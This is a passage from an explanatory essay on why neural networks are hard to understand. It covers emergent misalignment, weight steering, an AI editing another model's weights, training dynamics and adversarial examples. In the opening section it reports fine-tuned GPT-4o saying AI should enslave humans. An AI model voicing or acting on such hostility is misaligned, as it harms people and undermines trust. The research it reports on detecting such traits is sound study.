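Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it something specific. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning the holes. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The broad change did not occur when the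 training examples had the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a simple change to the weights is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice, including bad medical advice, and in one experiment they allowed only a rank-one update to a single matrix. Such an update consists of one list of numbers for the matrix's rows and another for its columns, and each weight changes by the product of its row's number and its column's number. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, 19,000 numbers can specify a change to all 70 million weights.

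This is a stronger case for premise 2 than super weights are. A model that has learned to write bad code or give bad medical advice, and then produces unprompted statements about enslaving people, is still working, which is more mysterious than a machine breaking when a part is removed. Most of its answers remain fluent, so the average loss on ordinary text would barely reveal the problem. Turner and colleagues note that researchers surveyed before Betley and colleagues published failed to predict the result.

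Still, the controls show that the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. Gradient descent searched for a change that would make the examples more probable. The change it found for one set of examples had broad effects, but the change it found for a very similar set did not. A random rank-one update of the same size would probably have done very little, as random changes usually do.

Researchers can also use weight changes whose effects they have already seen. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show some behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other to get a direction in which to move the weights. Moving a model's weights along one such direction reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and using a different direction made a model misaligned. The researchers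 also have preliminary evidence that these directions can reveal worrying traits during training, before anyone finds a question that the model answers badly. They can look for these traits by measuring what two earlier changes did, without understanding the weights themselves.

### Weight-space programming

In November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that an AI could choose useful changes to another network's weights by reasoning about them, a method they called weight-space programming (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). In the paper's best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's weights, or 0.016 percent. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

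In the mode where Qwen "thinks" at length before answering, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of room. It reached the 32,768-token limit on 93 percent of the MATH-500 problems. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used Astra's published logs to reconstruct how Astra fixed this.

Astra wrote four short pieces of useful reasoning and a version of each that got stuck in a loop. It ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the 1,024 numbers that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Then it averaged these numbers separately over the looping texts and the useful ones, and took the difference. The difference is a "loop direction", the way Qwen's internal values shift when the model starts to repeat itself.

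In each layer, every hidden neuron adds its own fixed list of 1,024 numbers to the running total, multiplied by its activation. That list is a column of a weight matrix. If w is such a column and u is the loop direction (scaled to length 1), the product u·w measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards looping. Astra replaced each chosen column by

w − α(u·w)u

Setting α = 1 removes the neuron's push towards looping, while setting α = 6 turns a push of 0.5 towards looping into a push of 2.5 away from it. The edit is another rank-one update because every column changes by a multiple of the same vector u.

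Astra still had to decide which columns to change and how large α should be. It could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts, so it tried different versions on layers 15 and 19:

| Columns changed in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction in place of the loop direction, accuracy reached only 12.5 percent, as one would expect if most directions are flat. Astra settled on the last version, which changes 131,072 weights (64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers). The edit also helped with other tasks, raising Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent. The edited model still hit the token limit on a third of the MATH-500 problems.

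### What the edit fixed

The edit stopped Qwen from getting stuck in loops, but it probably didn't make the model any better at mathematics. Takehi and colleagues, quoted in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), say that this "lets the model finish answers it could already work out." Qwen's documentation warns about loops in thinking mode, which is off by default.

The day after the MIT post appeared, a GitHub user re-ran the experiment. With the original settings, the unedited model scored 7.2 percent, close to the MIT result. With thinking off and the same token limit, it scored between 44.0 and 51.7 percent, depending on how one counts answers. Turning off thinking had raised the score about as much as Astra's edit. The score without thinking fell to 30.0 percent with a limit of 8,000 tokens, so it depends heavily on the token limit.

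A separate replication by Jonathan Coletti, which Novaknown also reports, tested both versions of the model in both modes on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Astra's edit | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The same edit adds 43 points with thinking on and takes away about 2 with thinking off. As in the nine-parameter network, the effect of a change depends on the input, though this model has some 800 million weights. The edited model with thinking on scored 4 points above the original with thinking off, so the edit may be useful. But at the default settings, the edited model is slightly worse than the original. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights. That is true, but most users want correct answers and don't mind how they get them.

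Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this a fair negative control. Maier also points out that each number of test batches was tried only once. Astra's edit raised Qwen's instruction-following score to 49.0 percent with 10 batches, but only to 39.9 percent with 25. Nobody knows how much a second attempt with 50 batches would differ.

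Much smaller edits can also stop the loops. Barry noticed that choosing the columns and their strengths is a linear program, a standard problem in which a computer minimises a sum subject to inequalities. The solution is the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from the loop direction by a set amount while hardly moving the useful ones. Using Astra's loop direction, this method changed about 16,000 weights, and the edited model scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for Astra's edit in the same test.

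In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients, which the MIT team had ruled out. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers that Qwen had given to practice problems. Training between 140 and 139,750 weights for two to nine minutes raised the score with a limit of 4,096 tokens from 15.4 percent to between 39.0 and 45.5 percent. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3 percent. In the OLMo experiment, random weights had worked well and the largest weights had failed, so neither choosing weights at random nor choosing the important ones is reliable.

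Syed also combined the two edits. With the longer token limit, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1 percent, and a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit scored 46.7. If their gains over the original 7.9 percent added up, the two together would score about 91 percent. They scored 62.2, which is still the best result of the three. Adding the separate effects gives a bad prediction this time too, off by almost 30 points compared with 0.01 for the nine-parameter network. Both edits address the same fault, so an answer that either edit can fix alone counts only once in the combined score.

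### Whether anyone foresaw the effect

Takehi and colleagues say that Astra's abilities go "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms." Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, disagrees. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), he argues that any competent researcher would have tried the same thing by writing some looping texts and some normal ones, finding the difference, and cutting back the weights that contribute to it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues make a more precise case in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026). They show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They also note that Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible problem.

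Goedecke wrote after the answer was known, and hindsight makes a method look more obvious than it was. But the method was already known, and according to the logs, Astra didn't work out the result from the weights either. Barry reports that finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, while finding the strengths by trial and error took about 8 hours. Simple reasoning suggests α = 1, which cancels the push exactly, but that was far from the best choice. Astra or a person could predict that pushing against the loop direction would reduce looping, but neither could tell how hard to push without running the model.

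Other experiments by the MIT team give better evidence of foresight. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorts them by the information and tools Astra had. In three, Astra got the raw numbers but had no tools and could not run the network. One of these used a network with about 172,000 weights to control a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. The car had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure. It changed 3.5 percent of the weights in a single try, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

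Here an AI predicted what a change to a trained network's weights would do, which a person probably couldn't have done by reading 172,000 numbers. But this was only one edit to one network, which is thousands of times smaller than Qwen. In a different test, Astra had to find the version of Gemma 3 270M that someone had trained to be sycophantic. Maier reports that it failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once it could see which earlier words the models attended to, it chose correctly in three out of three pairs, but there is a one in eight chance of doing that by guessing.

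Later work suggests that AI systems, like people, are better at measuring what a change should do than at deducing it. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four leading models to edit the weights of weaker ones so that they could do new tasks. In most runs, the stronger model put examples of the task in the weaker model's prompt, measured how that model's internal values shifted, and then edited the weights to produce the same shift without the examples. This worked about as well as fine-tuning and usually left the weaker model's perplexity on other text unchanged, but the edited models did worse when the wording of the request changed.

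An edit that works in one network may also be useless in another. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that calculates an edit from a network's weights. Running the program on a separately trained network produced a new edit that worked there too, but copying the first network's edit number for number did not reproduce the gain. The program carried over because it calculated each edit from that network's own weights.

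*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several AI models on 42 tasks of this sort, using networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them. They could not yet patch language models or tell impossible edits from merely hard ones.

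## Why knowing the training procedure does not reveal what was learned

Since finished weights are so hard to read, it might help to look at how training produced them. Each step of gradient descent multiplies each weight's slope by the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from that weight. In the earlier example, η was one tenth.

A program that trains a neural network is short. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the network's design, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step.

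No line of the training program gives the final value of any weight. The weights start as random numbers, and the program adjusts them using slopes calculated from the data, so a person who wants the final weights has to run the program. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems. The result is sensitive to the initial weights, the weights influence one another's changes during training, and the process depends on the training data.

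### The starting weights

Even a very simple equation can be sensitive to its starting value. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology, a formula that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, x is 0.530 if it started at 0.51 and 0.996 if it started at 0.52.

For neural networks, Stein and Raidl focus more on how programmers draw the random starting weights than on the exact values. If the weights are too large, many sigmoid-like neurons start on the nearly flat ends of their curves, where learning is very slow. In a 2010 experiment they cite, changing only the range of the starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percent. In another, a network learned with one range but not with a different one.

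Machine learning researchers have an exact description of the system they study, unlike meteorologists, who can't measure the whole atmosphere. But according to Stein and Raidl, machine learning researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to tell roughly what a choice will lead to without doing the full calculation. Stein and Raidl say that researchers often guess when choosing how to initialise the weights.

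Researchers can often predict whether training will get going, though not which solution it will reach. Simon and colleagues describe a rule that keeps activations from exploding or dying out in wide layers by shrinking the starting weights in proportion to the square root of the layer's width. The rule relies on the same partial cancellation that makes rounding errors fairly harmless. A more recent method lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.

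The exact starting values matter for that second question. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They made two copies of the network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions.

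Kwok and colleagues tested whether two trained networks were in the same low-loss region by blending their weights in various proportions and measuring the loss of each blend. If the loss rises between the two networks, a "barrier" separates them. Changes at the start of training reliably produced large barriers. The same changes made 0.5 percent of the way through had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about 10 percent of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network with a gentler start to training was more stable, but not completely stable.

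The comparison with a butterfly causing a storm is slightly inexact, because the gap between the copies did not grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with some prior training were far more stable when fine-tuned for a new task. For language models, though, longer initial training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, and nobody has a firm explanation for this.

### Different weights, same function

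A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, because swapping neurons within a layer doesn't change the output. If someone swaps the two hidden neurons of the nine-parameter network, the output neuron adds the same two contributions in the opposite order.

Averaging the parameters of the original network and the swapped copy gives both hidden neurons a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.5. For the four inputs in the earlier table, the averaged network outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, when the right answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Its mean squared error is 1.69, although both of the networks being averaged have zero error. This barrier between the two networks exists only because their hidden neurons are in a different order.

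Kwok and colleagues checked whether reordering could explain their results. They used an algorithm to rearrange one network's neurons to match the other's, but the barriers didn't shrink. The algorithm may miss the best arrangement, but in earlier work it had lowered barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so it should have helped here if order were the main difference. Networks with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations near the output. Changing one starting weight therefore probably produces a network that works differently, even if it is about as accurate.

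### How the weights affect one another

The slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so every update changes the slopes that determine the next update, which Stein and Raidl call feedback.

When the nine-parameter network trained only its last weight, the error shrank by a fifth at each step. A person can skip the steps, because the error after t of them is 0.8^t. Suppose training also adjusts the second hidden neuron's bias, still using only the input (1, 1), and starts with both numbers at −1. The slope for the output weight is now 2 × error × activation, and the slope for the bias is 2 × error × output weight, so each number's next move depends on the other. The neuron's activation, a, starts at 1 and changes according to

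a → a + 2ηa(2 − a²)

The output weight is always −a, so the output is 2 − a². The right answer is 0. What happens depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate η | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Settles at 0 |
| 0.3 | Ends up alternating between about −0.60 and 0.93 |
| 0.45 | Sticks at 2 after two steps |

In the last case, the second step makes the neuron's sum negative. ReLU turns the sum into zero, both slopes become zero, and neither number changes again. Although this system has only two numbers and a one-line formula, most people would still need to work through some steps to find out what it does.

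Nobody has a usable formula for how the individual weights in a realistic network change during training, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them. Stein and Raidl see this reliance on experiments as the main way that feedback limits understanding. They cite critics who say that machine learning experiments often favour the result their designers want, use vague concepts and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold. Some published findings have failed to replicate.

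Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped how training depends on the learning rate. The network had 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Each layer had its own learning rate, and Sohl-Dickstein trained the network with every combination on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, keeping the starting weights and the data fixed. The resulting image took nearly 17 million training runs and uses one colour where training worked and another where the loss diverged. Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the boundary between the two regions about fifty times, doubling the magnification each time.

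The boundary kept showing new detail across more than ten powers of ten in scale. This happened with ReLU and with another nonlinear function, with random batches of data, and even with a single training example. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a filled area has a dimension of 2. The boundaries' dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025). Close to such a boundary, a person could know both learning rates to many decimal places and still not know whether training would work.

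Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to examine, and expects some parts of the boundary to be smooth. Far from the boundary, a small change in the learning rate doesn't affect whether training succeeds. But the best settings are usually near the boundary, so engineers can't simply avoid it.

This unpredictability appears even in problems with a single adjustable number, so size isn't its cause. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) describes fractal boundaries in such problems, where the loss is a simple curve with a cosine ripple added. The ripple only has to be strong enough that the curve is no longer a plain bowl.

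### What the data leave open

A network has to depend on its training data to learn anything, but the effects of particular data are hard to foresee. Stein and Raidl mention experiments in which showing a network easy shapes before difficult ones changed how well it did on new images. In another experiment they cite, an invisibly small change to one training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They also suspect that explanations of how one dataset shapes training may not carry over to other datasets, but they know of no study that has tested this.

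The data may also fail to determine what the network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 1.2 and D is 1. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so which pair a fitting program returns depends on where it started. Yet at the peak of the first epidemic 30 percent of the population is infected at once, compared with 1.5 percent in the second.

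The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. They tested the models on ordinary photographs, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
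|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models scored almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs didn't help predict which models would do better on corrupted images. Even on ordinary photographs, pairs of models gave different answers 16 percent of the time on average.

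Seeds can also affect more sensitive behaviour, such as how much a model relies on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of the language model BERT that work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but their treatment of "he" and "she" followed the real share of women in various occupations to different degrees, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Someone with the code, the data and the test score would not know whether a version relied heavily on such stereotypes. But they could find out by testing for it, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend.

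### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this difficulty may be unavoidable. Networks learn by responding to data through gradients that depend on all the weights, so removing these properties would change how machine learning works. The experiments support this conclusion, at least for current methods. Kwok and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to starting weights but could not eliminate it.

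The opacity may not be permanent even if the properties are. Stein and Raidl illustrate feedback with predators and their prey. The number of prey limits how often each predator makes a catch, and each catch reduces that number. No formula describes all the individual hunts, but two short equations describe how the populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl accept that a coarser description of this kind could be a promising way to study networks. Their argument is therefore strong against trying to follow every weight through training, but much weaker against looking for a network's equivalent of population sizes.

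### Laws of training

Simon and colleagues think that such coarser descriptions exist and that a scientific theory of training is emerging from them. Part of their evidence is that scaling laws are very regular, which leads them to expect a simple explanation, although nobody can yet calculate the laws' exponents from the data and the network's design.

The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature, the biggest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In a bowl with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last. In the two-number example, the sharpness at the solution is 8, so the learning rate has to be below 2/8 = 0.25, which is why 0.1 worked and 0.3 didn't.

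In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that when a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpness tends to rise past 2/η, although one would expect successful training to stay below that value. The weights then start to bounce from side to side, and the loss goes up. Next, the sharpness drops and the bouncing dies down. This cycle repeats while the loss falls over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

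Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain it by averaging over the bounces. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the middle of a valley w̄, in the steepest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness grows fastest. As the weights bounce, x is positive about as much as it is negative, so the middle term averages out. But x² is never negative, so the last term remains. On average, the weights therefore follow

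dw̄/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². The weights move towards lower loss and also towards lower sharpness. Cohen and colleagues don't fit σ² to the data. They calculate the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. They call the resulting smooth path a central flow, and a version of the equation covers several steep directions at once. The two-number example can't save itself in this way, because none of its solutions has a sharpness below 8. A large network usually has flatter places to go.

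Cohen and colleagues used these equations to accurately predict the smoothed loss curves of six kinds of small network. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended the method to Adam, a more elaborate and widely used form of gradient descent. On networks with about 31,000 to 157,000 weights, the central flow for ordinary gradient descent stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the real path than the usual smooth approximation did. For Adam, it was roughly six to thirty times closer.

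These are impressive predictions about a process that looked irregular. However, both teams trained on the full dataset at every step, while companies train large models on random batches of it. Also, nobody has proved that the flows must track training. Cohen and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger networks, but checking this would take too much computing power.

Simon and colleagues also report similarities between networks trained separately. For example, image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, and the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. If such similarities are general, the differences between runs may matter less than the butterfly effect suggests. But, as they acknowledge, how similar two networks look depends on the measure. The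 ResNet-50 models agreed on 84 percent of ordinary photographs, which is enough for a theory of what such networks have in common but little help to someone who cares about one of the other photographs.

### What the laws would leave unexplained

A mature theory of this kind could explain why training stays stable, how the learning rate changes the path training takes, and how the average loss depends on model size. But Simon and colleagues write that following individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless", and that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics and leave the equivalent of biology to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the parts inside trained networks.

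Central flows are a good example of this limit. They are useful because one short equation explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η in many different networks, but Regis and Chewi say that computing them takes more computation than the training they describe. The calculation also produces only another long list of weights. For one of the fifty ResNet-50 models, the list would have about 25 million entries, and someone would still have to work out what in them makes that model better at recognising pixelated photographs than the other forty-nine.

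## What happens when the input is changed slightly

When both inputs of the nine-parameter network equal t, their sum is 2t, and the output is also 2t as t goes from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the second hidden neuron switches on and the output becomes 2t − 2(2t − 1), which is 2 − 2t. Raising t from 0.40 to 0.41 therefore raises the output by 0.02, while raising t from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers it by 0.02.

A person can foresee all the effects of such small changes to this network's input, because the output has only three straight stretches: a flat one for t below 0, a rising one and a falling one. Premise 3, that nobody can foresee these effects, is therefore false for this network.

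### Straight pieces

Any network whose only nonlinear step is ReLU is made of pieces like these. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each layer only takes weighted sums, so the whole network computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Researchers use the term "linear region" for each part of the input space where this is true.

The input gradient is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. In the small network, it is (1, 1) in the rising region and (−1, −1) in the falling one. One computation gives the whole input gradient of a large network, just as one computation gives the gradient for all its weights. If a change keeps the input in the same region, the gradient predicts its effect exactly. Transformers don't have perfectly straight pieces, because attention multiplies activations together, so the gradient only approximates the effect of a change.

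The number of regions matters because the gradient can mislead once a change crosses into another one. In theory there can be a huge number. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a network with one input and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the maximum is at least

n^(L−1) × (n + 1)

With three layers of 64 neurons, this is 266,240 pieces. The same 192 neurons in a single layer can make at most 193.

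But networks that come near the maximum are fragile. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known design whose output is a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. It uses only 3n + 4 neurons, so 64 neurons give about a million teeth. A little random noise in the weights destroys most of them. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments there was about one piece per neuron, which would be roughly 192 for the earlier example. Training the networks to recognise handwritten digits hardly changed this.

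A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many bends, the sum must cross zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination between weights. Random weights provide neither, and gradient descent doesn't seem to produce them easily. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorise random data, a task where more regions between bends would help, but the number of regions stayed close to its starting value.

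A line through the input space crosses only a few hundred bends, but nobody could list all the regions of this small network of 192 neurons. A flat slice through the input space contains about 18,000 regions, or half the square of the number of neurons. For all 784 pixels of a small image, the only upper limit that Hanin and Rolnick give is 2¹⁹², about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is the number of ways to switch 192 neurons on and off.

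The regions are also small. The distance from a typical input to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. With 192 neurons, that is less than 0.01, which is how far an input moves when one pixel changes by 0.01. When an input crosses a boundary, the output's slope changes but its value doesn't jump, because the neuron that switches has an activation of zero at that point.

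### The steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In a network made of straight pieces with one output, it is the length of the longest input gradient. For the nine-parameter network, that is √2, or about 1.41.

Finding the exact constant of a large network is hard, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. Each layer can lengthen a change by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is a limit for the whole network. For the nine-parameter network, the factors are 2 and √5, so the limit is about 4.47, more than three times the true value. The limit is too high because the change that the first layer lengthens most is not one that the second layer lengthens most.

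In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet, an influential network for recognising photographs, could magnify a change in its input. The limits for its eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying them gives a limit of about 793,000 for the whole network, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a small limit would guarantee that no tiny change to a photograph could alter the answer, but a large one doesn't prove that such a change exists.

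### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and found one for every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet had correctly recognised a series of photographs, but it classified the altered versions as ostriches. People can hardly see the changes, which altered pixel values by an average of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

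Random changes do much less damage than targeted ones. One network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, got every image wrong after targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Larger random changes, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. Another network still classified about half of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely make them out.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that networks are "fairly discontinuous". A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are too close to linear, and that this is enough to make them vulnerable to small changes when the input consists of many numbers.

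Take a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each value changes by one step, 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the sum the same way, and it moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. The sum then typically moves by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

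The aligned change affects the sum 388 times as much, even though both changes move each pixel value by the same amount. If the sum is an answer's score in a softmax, adding 5.9 to it multiplies the odds of that answer relative to any other by about 365.

This argument doesn't depend on hidden layers, so it should also apply to models without them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model that had one weight per pixel, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the original images. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, it misclassified 99 percent, though people can still read such images easily.

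That model isn't a black box in the specialist's sense, because it calculates only one weighted sum, and a person can read from the weights which change would do the most harm. So the existence of adversarial examples is poor evidence that people don't understand a network. Adversarial examples show that small changes can have large effects, but not that people can't foresee those effects, which is premise 3.

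The linear account is not quite right for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, with more bends in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the account. That seems too strong a verdict on the account as a whole, because Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network with hidden layers on 89.4 percent of digits using only the gradient at the original image. The path to an adversarial example evidently has too few bends to make the gradient useless as a guide.

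Training on adversarial examples can reduce the vulnerability. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the network's error rate on such examples fell to 17.9 percent. Training on images with random noise barely helped, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

### Patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples often fool more than one network. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digit images. They took changes that fooled the first network, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel, and tried them on the second. The second network got 43 percent of the images wrong, compared with 2.7 percent when the changes were random noise of the same size. If the weaknesses were accidents of one network's weights, the second network should have shared few of them.

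In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the two networks had learned the same real patterns from their data. Some patterns help identify an object but are so faint that a small change can reverse them.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that pixel values in photographs of cats were on average half a step brighter than in photographs of dogs, and that otherwise each value varied independently by about 50 steps. No person could see the difference. But adding up all 150,528 values would identify the animal about 97 percent of the time, because the variation mostly cancels and the half steps don't. Darkening every value in a cat photograph by one step would then make the sum look like a dog's. (Real pixels aren't independent, so real patterns must be more complicated.)

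Ilyas and colleagues define useful and robust features for a task with two classes, where the label y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over all images x is positive, which means that the feature tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

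Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting collection looks like photographs with the wrong labels. They trained new networks on it and tested them on normal photographs with the right labels:

| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs |
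|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% |
| Altered, with a fixed new class for each old one | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. The last row is the most convincing result. If every dog in that row was relabeled "cat", a network that learned what a dog looks like would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new networks did much better than guessing, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

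This explains only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher constructed others from which a network can't learn anything useful about normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation in terms of ears and tails will be easy to follow but inaccurate, and an accurate one will mention things that mean nothing to people. They think researchers can only avoid this problem by changing how networks are trained. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, argues that many of the faint patterns are entangled with ones people do recognise, so they may be easier to interpret than they look.

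Some small changes have large but predictable effects. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports single, barely visible patterns that make a network misclassify most natural images they are added to. The same pattern also works on other networks. Someone who has seen it work on a hundred photographs can confidently predict its effect on the next one.

### Changing the wording of a prompt

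A pixel's value can change by as little as 1/255, but the smallest change to a language model's input replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Replacing a token swaps one long list of numbers for another. The closest thing in text to an imperceptible change is therefore one that preserves the meaning.

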